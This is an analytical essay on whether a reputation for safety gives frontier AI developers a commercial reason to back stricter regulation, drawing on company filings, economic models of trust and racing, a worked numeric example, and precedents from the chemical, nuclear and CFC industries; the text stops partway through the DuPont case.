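# Does commercial trust in safety give AI developers a reason to support stricter regulation?

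## The claim and the two steps it depends on

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Most of them have made safety commitments, public promises to test, safeguard, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. They also compete for enterprise customers, the businesses and public bodies that buy models or AI tools for their own work. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group on AI policy, three US states had enacted statutes on frontier safety by August 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

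The familiar argument that commercial trust in safety gives AI developers a reason to support stricter regulation has two steps. The first is that safety commitments win or keep customers. The second is that a developer with this advantage gains from stricter laws, because they would require its rivals to do what it already does.

People who like Anthropic tend to describe the first step. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a company profile in Fortune, includes the heading "Safety leads to sales." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability." A manager at the software company Salesforce said its customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought the Claude models were more secure. Critics tend to describe the second step. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, accused Anthropic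 of "regulatory capture", that is, of playing up threats to win support for rules it was best placed to meet.

OpenAI makes its own version of the claim. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called strong safeguards part of the infrastructure that widespread adoption requires. This is a claim about trust in AI as a whole. If it is right, every developer sells more when the public trusts the technology, and a developer can want a law even if its reputation is no better than its competitors'.

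Either step can hold without the other. If safety does sell, a bank might choose one developer over another because it tests its models more rigorously. A law that makes the other developer run the same tests removes the bank's reason for its choice, and may leave the careful developer worse off. If customers care only about price and coding ability, a large developer could still gain from a law with high fixed costs, since a small rival has fewer sales to spread them over. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) analyzed OpenAI's federal proposal and described audit and evaluation requirements as a "tollbooth" that a startup meets when it tries to enter the frontier tier. A developer might also want one federal law in place of many state ones, whether or not customers trust its models.

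### Two things called safety

"Safety" means two different things in this argument. Product trust is a buyer's confidence that a model is reliable, secure and private in the buyer's own use. An insurer, for example, wants to know that the model will not invent a clause in a policy or reveal one client's records to another. Catastrophic-risk safety means measures against large harms to people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as safeguards that stop a stranger from using the model to design a virus.

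Buyers pay for product trust more readily because they bear the losses when it is missing. The insurer that relies on an invented clause loses money, and it can find many such errors by testing the model on its own files. The victims of the virus, by contrast, are mostly people who never signed a contract with the developer. The insurer cannot test the safeguard or learn from years of ordinary use whether it works; economists call such a product a credence good. Choosing the more careful developer does not protect the insurer either, because the virus could just as well come from someone using a different company's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a standard market failure, in which companies have less incentive to invest in safety because harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many fall on third parties.

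Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The warning appeared in its S-1, the document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its first public share sale. A price agreed between a developer and an insurer in Ohio is unlikely to reflect a loss of that size.

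Some safety work both protects customers and reduces catastrophic risk, and this overlap provides the best case for the first step. A model that resists manipulation is harder to turn against the company that deployed it and harder to use for making weapons. Kahn reported that many enterprise customers credit Anthropic with guardrails of this kind, and listed bioweapon instructions, company secrets and hate speech together as the outputs they stop. Research on why a model produces a given answer can also serve both purposes. But plenty of work on catastrophic risk doesn't benefit customers. If a developer holds back a finished model for another two months of testing, customers gain nothing during those months and may well buy from another company.

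Evidence that enterprise customers want secure and dependable models does not yet show that they reward safety from catastrophic risks, which most laws on frontier AI address. Khan noted that OpenAI's proposal defines safety by extreme cases (cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself) and leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which are closer to what purchasing staff worry about.

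### Four levels of governance

"Stricter regulation" is just as broad a phrase. The proposals in circulation fall into roughly four levels.

| Level | What the law requires of a developer | Who decides whether a model ships |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety practices and report serious incidents | The developer |
| Outside testing and audit | Let an independent body test models or check compliance | The developer |
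| Approval before release | Meet a safety standard that the government can enforce by blocking a release | The government |
| Limits on pace | Keep capability growth slow enough for safety work to keep up | The government, or developers under common rules |

California's SB 53 is a disclosure law. In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei said it requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Lawfare reported that startups dispute that such exemptions spare them.

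OpenAI, for example, backs one level of regulation and opposes the next. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, called for disclosure, yearly independent audits and a mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would carry out the evaluation. Its job would be to recommend fixes, "not to approve or block deployments," and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

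Eight days later, Anthropic proposed in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. The rules would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and its developer either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

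In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that Anthropic had supported little beyond transparency laws in 2025 because binding rules written too early might miss the real risks. He now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, but advised against going further yet. By September he was also asking for limits on the pace of AI development.

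Supporting one level of regulation does not always mean supporting the levels below it. OpenAI's June blueprint denies the government a veto over releases, yet a September post by Lehane cited that blueprint and asked governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, which is close to a limit on pace. Governments can also require approval without a statute. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. A developer in that position may favour an approval law simply because written criteria are easier to plan for than unwritten ones, a reason unrelated to its reputation among customers.

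### How the developers earn their money

How much a reputation for safety could be worth depends on who the customers are. Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that depends on enterprise customers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimates that they supplied about 80% of its revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The top five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months, and nearly half of revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic.

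OpenAI grew through ChatGPT, its consumer chatbot, and about 60% of its revenue came from consumers at the start of 2026. Finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders that by August business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to a CNBC story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026).

For the other four, selling models is one business among several. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Google also rents out computing power and sells access to its Gemini models. Microsoft sells office software and cloud services, and puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into its products. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

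Amodei has argued that these differences matter for safety. He told Kahn that consumer-focused companies tend to make money from attention, through advertising, and so have an incentive to make their products addictive. A focus on enterprises, he said, brings a developer's incentives closer to its customers' interest in safety. The argument distinguished his company from OpenAI more clearly in December 2025 than it does now, because OpenAI has since acquired most of any reason to be careful that comes from selling to businesses.

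### The race to the top and the race to the bottom

Amodei's larger theory is that one developer's good practice can lead others to follow, which he calls the race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states the aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete." Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explained that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to induce them at other companies, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

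His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some practice it is known for, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers, or for media." He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thinks it works best when the careful company is also in the lead, though he admits that leading speeds up the whole field.

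This account mentions customers in only one sentence, qualified by "sometimes." The race to the top could work entirely through hiring, even if safety never affected a sale. It is also in tension with the commercial argument, because if rivals copy the practice, it stops setting its inventor apart. Amodei would presumably count that as success, but an investor who had paid for the differentiation might not.

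The opposing argument is that competition pushes every developer to drop safety work that slows it down. *Brookings' With AI, we need both competition and safety (2024)* argues that without enforceable standards, some companies cut corners for profit and society bears the consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the point that matters most for sales, that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* concludes that developers neglect catastrophic risks the most and that "competition is driving a race to the bottom." *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks (2025)* allows for some profit motive to build safe AI, if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but expects fierce competition to distort that motive.

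Developers have some selfish reason to hold back, since a disaster could ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* models this as a game between two firms. Once capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Evenly matched firms pause while the gap between capabilities and safety is small but race when it is large, so in this model self-interest stops restraining them at about the point where restraint is most needed.

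Amodei grants that the race to the bottom is "very real" but thinks the race to the top can counteract it. His own company's conduct suggests that it can do so only to a limited extent. Anthropic has committed on its own to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the filing to mean that the company will not slow its capabilities work unless the whole industry does. A developer may therefore want binding rules for a different reason, which is that customers do not reward its caution and it cannot afford to be cautious alone. Regulation would benefit such a developer in the sense of sparing it a cost, but the first step of the familiar argument would be false.

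### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for the first step would be customers switching between models of similar ability and price after a developer makes or breaks a safety commitment. Purchasing questionnaires that ask about weapons misuse or loss of control would also help. Questionnaires that ask only where data is stored would support product trust, but they wouldn't show whether customers care about those wider risks. Revenue growth alone is weak evidence, because better models also increase sales. Kahn found that Claude was winning enterprise customers largely because it did their work better, especially in coding. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* likewise linked OpenAI's rebound to demand for newer models and enterprise products. Evidence against the first step would include sales that hold up after a developer breaks a safety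 commitment, or sales it loses because it kept one.

The second step requires comparing what a given law would cost the developer with what it would cost its rivals, and judging whether the difference would bring in business. A company telling investors that it expects a law to increase its sales would directly support this step. A warning of lost revenue from the same law would be evidence against it, though securities filings are designed to emphasise bad news.

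Public support for a bill is harder to interpret. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out its legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. It could support a law that loses it money and still meet that duty. Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, so support for such laws cannot show that a developer wants regulation because it has a special reputation for safety. Support for laws that require approval before release or limit the pace of development is a better test of whether commercial gain explains a company's position, because those laws could stop the company from releasing its own next model.

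## Economic theory: when a trusted company gains from a law

Economic theories of trust between buyers and sellers, and of companies that profit from regulation, predate commercial AI but support the idea that a reputation for safety can earn money. They give much less support to the idea that a company with such a reputation should want a law, because the law tends to give rivals the same trust that the company was charging for. There are exceptions, and some of them fit AI well.

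### How a reputation earns money

The basic problem arises when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated it with used cars. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value the same car at one and a half times as much. Every car ought to be sold, but buyers know only the price and the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. That car is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell.

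In Akerlof's used-car market, buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so the owner of a good car gets only the average price. A developer that spends money on safeguards its customers can't observe is in a similar position. Akerlof pointed out that the returns to good quality in such a market go mainly to sellers as a group, since one seller has little effect on the average. The remedies he listed included guarantees, brand names and licences like those doctors hold. A safety law is similar to a licence in that it sets a minimum quality, which may bring back buyers who stayed away. The careful developer gains from that, but so does every other developer that meets the standard.

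A brand name benefits only its owner. Akerlof described Indian firms called managing agencies, which ran businesses for investors when investors had good reason to fear fraud. Agencies known for honesty earned what he called a monopoly rent, a profit that existed because honest agencies were scarce. A law that made every agency honest would have helped Indian industry but taken that profit away from the agencies investors already trusted.

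Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how large such a profit has to be. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that buyers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. This threat doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because an honest firm then earns no profit from future customers. The firm does better to sell shoddy goods once at the full price. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality.

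The solution is a price above cost, which gives the firm future profits to lose. The firm keeps its promise as long as those profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5% per period, an extra profit of 10 per period is worth 200 today, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 200 in today's money. Klein and Leffler added that a firm can reassure buyers by spending on things that lose their value if it fails, such as advertising, because buyers can see what it stands to lose.

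This explains both how trust can be profitable and why a trusted firm might dislike regulation. Buyers pay the firm extra because no outside party enforces its promise. Once a regulator holds every seller to that promise, buyers can choose the cheapest.

The theory works only if buyers find out when a firm has cheated them. Klein and Leffler had in mind qualities that buyers discover through use, such as the noise of an appliance motor, which economists call experience characteristics. Safeguards against weapons misuse are instead a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced this category in 1973, with repairs as a typical case. If cheating never came to light, the developer would lose nothing by it, so no price premium would keep it honest. Some cheating does come to light through leaks, outside tests and accidents, so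 the market still gives developers a weak incentive to be honest.

### Gains that don't depend on trust

A company can also profit from a law that raises its rivals' costs, even if its customers don't care about safety. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, trace the idea to a 1968 analysis of wage negotiations, prompted by a case against an American mining firm, and credit Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) with the first formal model. Suppose a rule adds 1 to a firm's cost for each unit it sells and 5 to its rival's. The rival raises its price or sells less. If the market price rises by 3, the firm earns 2 more on each unit and may gain some of the rival's customers.

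Salop and Scheffman (1987) compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive others out of business. They argued that raising rivals' costs is a more credible strategy and can succeed even if the rivals survive and the firm starts without great market power.

A developer that already runs the tests a bill requires seems well placed to do this. But most of the theory, as Hviid and Olczak note, concerns costs that grow with each unit sold. The cost of an audit is mostly fixed. Google would pay roughly the same for one whether Gemini had a thousand business customers or a million. If a law exempts small companies, the audit fee gives no developer much advantage, because it is unlikely to change what the largest ones charge. A rule that delays releases could matter much more, since a developer without the required tests might lose months of sales while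 it builds them.

A company can use a bill against its rivals even if they support it too. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) showed that, under certain conditions, even the firms at a disadvantage can benefit from a regulation that raises costs.

Companies can also behave well to prevent a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of this in 2000, with pollution as the example. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether a law is worth the effort and expense of organising and lobbying for it. If the firms have already done enough, the further improvement from a law isn't worth it, and the citizens don't lobby. Firms have to do more to prevent a law when the threat of one is more credible.

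AI developers may also make safety commitments to prevent a law, and a developer that did so would oppose that law. So we can't infer from a commitment whether the developer supports regulation. The strategy is also less reliable when there are several developers. As Brookings put it, a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest link. If five developers hold back and a sixth does not, the public may demand a law anyway. The five would then have accepted limits for no benefit, and they may start to favor a law that at least binds the sixth.

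### Models of AI development

These theories leave out the race to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models only that race. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

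In the version where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety). With two teams, full enmity and a *μ* of 1, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same enmity and *μ*, the chance is 80%. With two teams that are half as hostile, it is zero.

The race becomes more dangerous if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. The chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. This is a reason to be careful with disclosure laws. Publishing how far ahead a developer is could make the race worse in a way that publishing how it tests its models may not.

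The model includes no customers and no law, but a law is easy to add. In the two-team case, each team's expected payoff is one quarter, because it wins half the time and half of its wins are disasters. If a law required both teams to choose full safety, each would still win half the time, but without disasters, so its expected payoff would double. Both teams would gain equally, and neither would need a better reputation than the other. This gives a developer a reason to support regulation if being cautious alone would make it more likely to lose, and that reason doesn't depend on selling safety.

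Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies in most industries make safe products because customers pay for safety, courts award damages and regulators set rules. They added that all of these pressures seem weaker in AI. As in the insurer's case, customers can't check the safeguards and many of the victims would be outsiders, but even AI developers have trouble measuring how safe a model is. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more.

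Askell and colleagues also thought that competition could cause a race to the bottom, and asked why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't end up in one. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. They also discussed facial recognition, where Microsoft had called for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards. Without such a law or liability for misuse, they reasoned, safeguards might cost a company more than they bring in, even if the company would prefer to have them.

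Their argument holds only if going first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they admitted that this may be wrong. Companies that arrive late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. If that is true of AI, developers have less reason to rush, and customers who prefer safer products have more influence.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied the relationship between a developer and a company that adapts its model for a particular use, such as health care. The developer first invests in performance and safety. The adapter then adds to both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the paper's economic model, buyers value safety, so the companies supply some of it without any law. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's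 model, for the finished product, or for both.

A weak minimum for the adapter alone can make the product less safe. In the simplest case that Laufer and colleagues study, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no law, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If a law requires the adapter to bring the product to at least 0.4, the developer makes slightly more profit by adding nothing and leaving the adapter to supply the whole 0.4. The product's safety then falls to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues proved that, across a wide class of cases, some minimum of this kind makes the product less safe.

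Minimums for both companies work much better. If the developer's model must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles, and each company's profit from safety rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome even without a law, but neither could rely on the other to contribute its share until the law required it. Laufer and colleagues also proved that, unless safety and performance strongly affect each other's costs, both companies gain when the minimums are slightly above the levels they would have chosen without a law.

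Of these models, this one offers the clearest argument that an AI developer could profit from a safety standard. But buyers in the model pay for safety, so it describes product trust better than protection against catastrophe. It also includes only one developer, so it can't show whether a careful developer would want the standard imposed on a careless one. The backfiring result suggests that a developer should prefer weak rules on the businesses that use its AI models to rules on the AI models themselves.

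Two other models are about when people come to trust AI in the first place. They use evolutionary game theory, in which people and companies copy whoever is doing better than they are. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes regulators with interests of their own. Users decide whether to trust AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Enforcement costs the regulators money and brings them nothing extra, so they gradually stop doing it. Heavier fines don't help, since nobody imposes them. If unsafe AI does users more harm than good, they stop using it.

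Outcomes are better when users can see which regulators do their job and trust AI only under those. Regulators' funding depends on people using AI, so they then have to enforce the rules to keep it. When each party gained 4 from people using safe AI, this arrangement worked if enforcement cost the regulator 0.5 but failed if it cost 5. A developer that hopes a law will make customers more willing to buy AI should therefore want a competent regulator as well as the law itself. Khan's doubts about whether CAISI has the staff and tools for its job are thus commercially relevant too.

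*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, users deal with the same developer repeatedly, and each check has a cost. The model can settle into three states: people avoid AI and it is unsafe, people use it widely although it is unsafe, or people use it widely and it is safe. It reaches the last state when the penalty for unsafe AI is higher than the cost of making it safe and the cost of checking is low enough for users to still check occasionally.

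In one simulation, developers became safe when the cost of checking was low, even though the penalty was only 0.1, far below the safety cost of 0.5. When a check cost 0.5, developers alternated between safe and unsafe, because users stopped checking whenever things were going well. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and people stopped using AI. This result is awkward for a company that sells trust, because the customers who trust it most are the least likely to notice if it becomes less safe.

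In both evolutionary models, a user can refuse AI but can't switch from an unsafe developer to a safe one, a simplification that Alalawi and colleagues acknowledged. The models are therefore relevant to OpenAI's claim that the whole industry sells more when the public trusts AI, but not to whether one developer profits from being safer than another.

### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, includes that competition again. Two developers, A and its rival, share a market with a yearly profit of 100. A spends 10 on safeguards and the rival spends nothing. A wins every safety-minded buyer and 40% of the others. If a law made the rival match A's safeguards, buyers would no longer have a reason to prefer A, so the two would split the market evenly. A would also pay 1 for paperwork, so it would earn 50 − 10 − 1 = 39.

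A gains from the law only if fewer than 15% of buyers are safety-minded. If 30% are, A wins those 30 plus 40% of the remaining 70, which makes 58. After paying for its safeguards, it earns 48 without the law and 39 with it, so the law costs it 9. If only 10% are safety-minded, A earns 36 without the law and gains 3 from it.

Suppose the rival also has a 12% chance each year of causing an accident so bad that customers turn away from AI in general, which would cost A 100. A's expected loss is 12 a year. If the law cuts the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to 2. With 30% of buyers safety-minded, A now earns 36 without the law and 37 with it, after these losses.

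| Safety-minded buyers | A's profit without the law | With the law | Without the law, after expected accident losses | With the law, after expected accident losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 39 | 24 | 37 |
| 15% | 39 | 39 | 27 | 37 |
| 30% | 48 | 39 | 36 | 37 |

At 30%, A gains slightly from the law, which reduces its expected accident losses by 10 when the break-even reduction is 9. Nobody knows the real figures for AI. A developer that thinks a rival's disaster is likely, and that customers would blame the whole industry for it, could reasonably support a law that a more optimistic developer with the same sales opposes.

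The example assumes that A has safeguards, but they don't pay for themselves when only 30% of buyers are safety-minded. Leaving accidents aside, A could drop them, split the market evenly with its rival and earn 50 instead of 48. The safeguards become profitable only when more than a third of buyers are safety-minded. But past that point the rival also earns more by adopting them, which is Amodei's "race to the top". A then loses its lead without any law, and a law would add only the cost of paperwork.

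With these numbers, profit alone can't explain a lasting lead in safety. A might still have one because a reputation takes years to copy, or because its managers care about people outside the market. Both explanations seem plausible for a real company.

### What kind of law a trusted company should want

In the example, the more customers A wins through safety, the less it needs a law that makes its rival equally safe. This is the opposite of the familiar argument, which holds that strong sales lead a company to support regulation. If a developer tells investors that its safety record wins many customers, they should worry about a law that gives every competitor the same record.

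This changes if buyers can't verify what developers tell them. Suppose that 30% of buyers are safety-minded, but half of them can't tell A's safeguards from its rival's promises, so they choose like everyone else. A then earns 39, the same as under the matching law. A disclosure law that let all safety-minded buyers see the difference, at the same paperwork cost of 1, would raise A's profit to 47 as long as the rival didn't respond. If a trusted company really is the safest, it therefore has a stronger commercial reason to support disclosure or independent audits than to support a standard that makes all developers equally safe.

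A law could also make the whole market larger, as in OpenAI's argument. At 30%, with accidents left out, total profit would have to grow from 100 to 118 for A to do as well under the matching law as without it. The rival, which earns 42 without the law, would need less growth, even if it paid for the same safeguards and paperwork. If regulation makes the public more willing to use AI, the developers with the weakest reputations may gain the most.

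Subsidies would suit A better than mandates. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposed tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified systems, along with preference in government purchasing. A would qualify at once and keep its lead until the rival caught up. Arbel also identified a problem for the race to the top. If safety is a market advantage, a company has reason to keep its best safety techniques to itself. He suggested letting companies patent these techniques but requiring them to license the patents to competitors at modest rates.

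In theory, a company that supports a binding standard will want one close to what it already does. In the example, a law that requires safeguards costing 10 leaves A with 39. A law that requires 20 leaves it with 29, because A pays the extra 10 and gains no customers. The rival would prefer a standard near zero. Each developer pays only for the part of a standard that goes beyond its current practice, so each has reason to propose its own practice as the law. A company may accept a slightly stricter standard if the law also binds a business partner, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues, or if a modest law now makes a harsher one less likely later.

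But a match between a company's practice and its proposals is only weak evidence of self-interest. A developer would also propose its own safeguards if it sincerely thought they were the right ones, or if it knew they worked and had tested no others. Support for a standard well above current practice is more informative, because neither higher sales nor higher costs for rivals can easily explain it. In the example, A would lose another 10 a year under such a standard. It might still support one because it fears an accident, because it fears losing a race it can't slow down alone, or because its managers think it is right.

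## Evidence from other industries

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators, the CFC producer DuPont and the big Chicago meatpackers all had money at stake in safety while new rules were under discussion. As far as the histories show, none of them was selling a reputation for being safer than its competitors. They accepted common rules after the public or foreign buyers had lost confidence in the whole industry, or when they expected a harsher law. But these cases are famous because something went wrong. A trusted company that quietly lobbied for a law in calm times would leave less of a record, so these four cases can't rule this out.

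### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. A company with a better safety record therefore got little credit for it.

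The large chemical companies wanted to restore the industry's reputation, and they knew that a few bad performers could bring regulation on everyone. In 1989 their trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much. Members assessed themselves every year, and the program required no outside check. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

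King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and type of production, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

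Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying the program did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the pace picked up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the program. One weakness of the study is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

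The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which is consistent with protecting a shared reputation. They also polluted more than similar companies. King and Lenox suggested that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer tell a careful company from one that has only signed the code. This is Akerlof's used-car problem again. It gives a careful AI developer a reason to be wary of voluntary codes that every competitor can sign.

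Responsible Care fits the theory that companies regulate themselves when they have lost trust and fear legislation, but it doesn't support the idea that trusted companies seek legislation. The program later became stricter. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that by 2002 the association had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government rules.

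### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators faced such a threat from the start, and their self-regulation worked much better. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explained that one more accident could have led the country to close every nuclear plant, because there are other ways to produce electricity. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, added that federal liability law had in effect made the operators one another's insurers.

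The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sent a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other operators, to inspect each nuclear site every two years. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including preparation and review. INPO graded the sites from 1, the best, to 5 and showed the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities at a private meeting. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. Better grades also lowered insurance premiums, and a company that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

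INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors had reported serious problems since 1984, including workers asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan as seriously flawed. Several of the owner's top executives eventually lost their jobs.

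American nuclear reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Emergency shutdowns also became less frequent. Taylor and Wolak gave much of the credit to INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, though mergers, changes at the federal agency and new pricing rules also played a part. King and Lenox thought INPO succeeded where the chemical industry's Responsible Care program failed because INPO had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and a federal agency could punish members that cheated.

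The US nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident is the best historical example of reputation spillover, the loss of trust in a whole industry after one company's accident. It shows why a company would want its competitors to be safe, but not that it would ask for a new law, because the plant operators were already under federal regulation. The operators also didn't use safety to win customers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, which led inspectors to soften their criticism, and later gave each report only to the plant's owner.

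Taylor and Wolak contrasted nuclear power with banking, where they saw no similar pressure from other companies to avoid excessive risk. People regard banks as essential, so a scandal at one bank doesn't threaten to close them all. If businesses can still do without AI, a disaster at one developer might drive customers away from every developer. If businesses come to depend on AI as they do on banks, they would be more likely to switch to another developer, which might even gain from the accident.

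### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is the usual example of a company that profited from a law it supported. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but argued against regulation in the meantime.

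Consumers reacted to CFCs faster than the government did, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other large brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. So buyers can care about a harm that reaches far beyond themselves, at least when cheap alternatives such as pump sprays exist. But they turned against all CFCs, and no careful CFC producer benefited.

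The United States then banned most CFC sprays, while European governments let their own companies keep selling them. American producers were left with too many factories and thin profits. DuPont had looked for substitutes, but they cost more, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. When the threat of further regulation faded in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped paying for the research.

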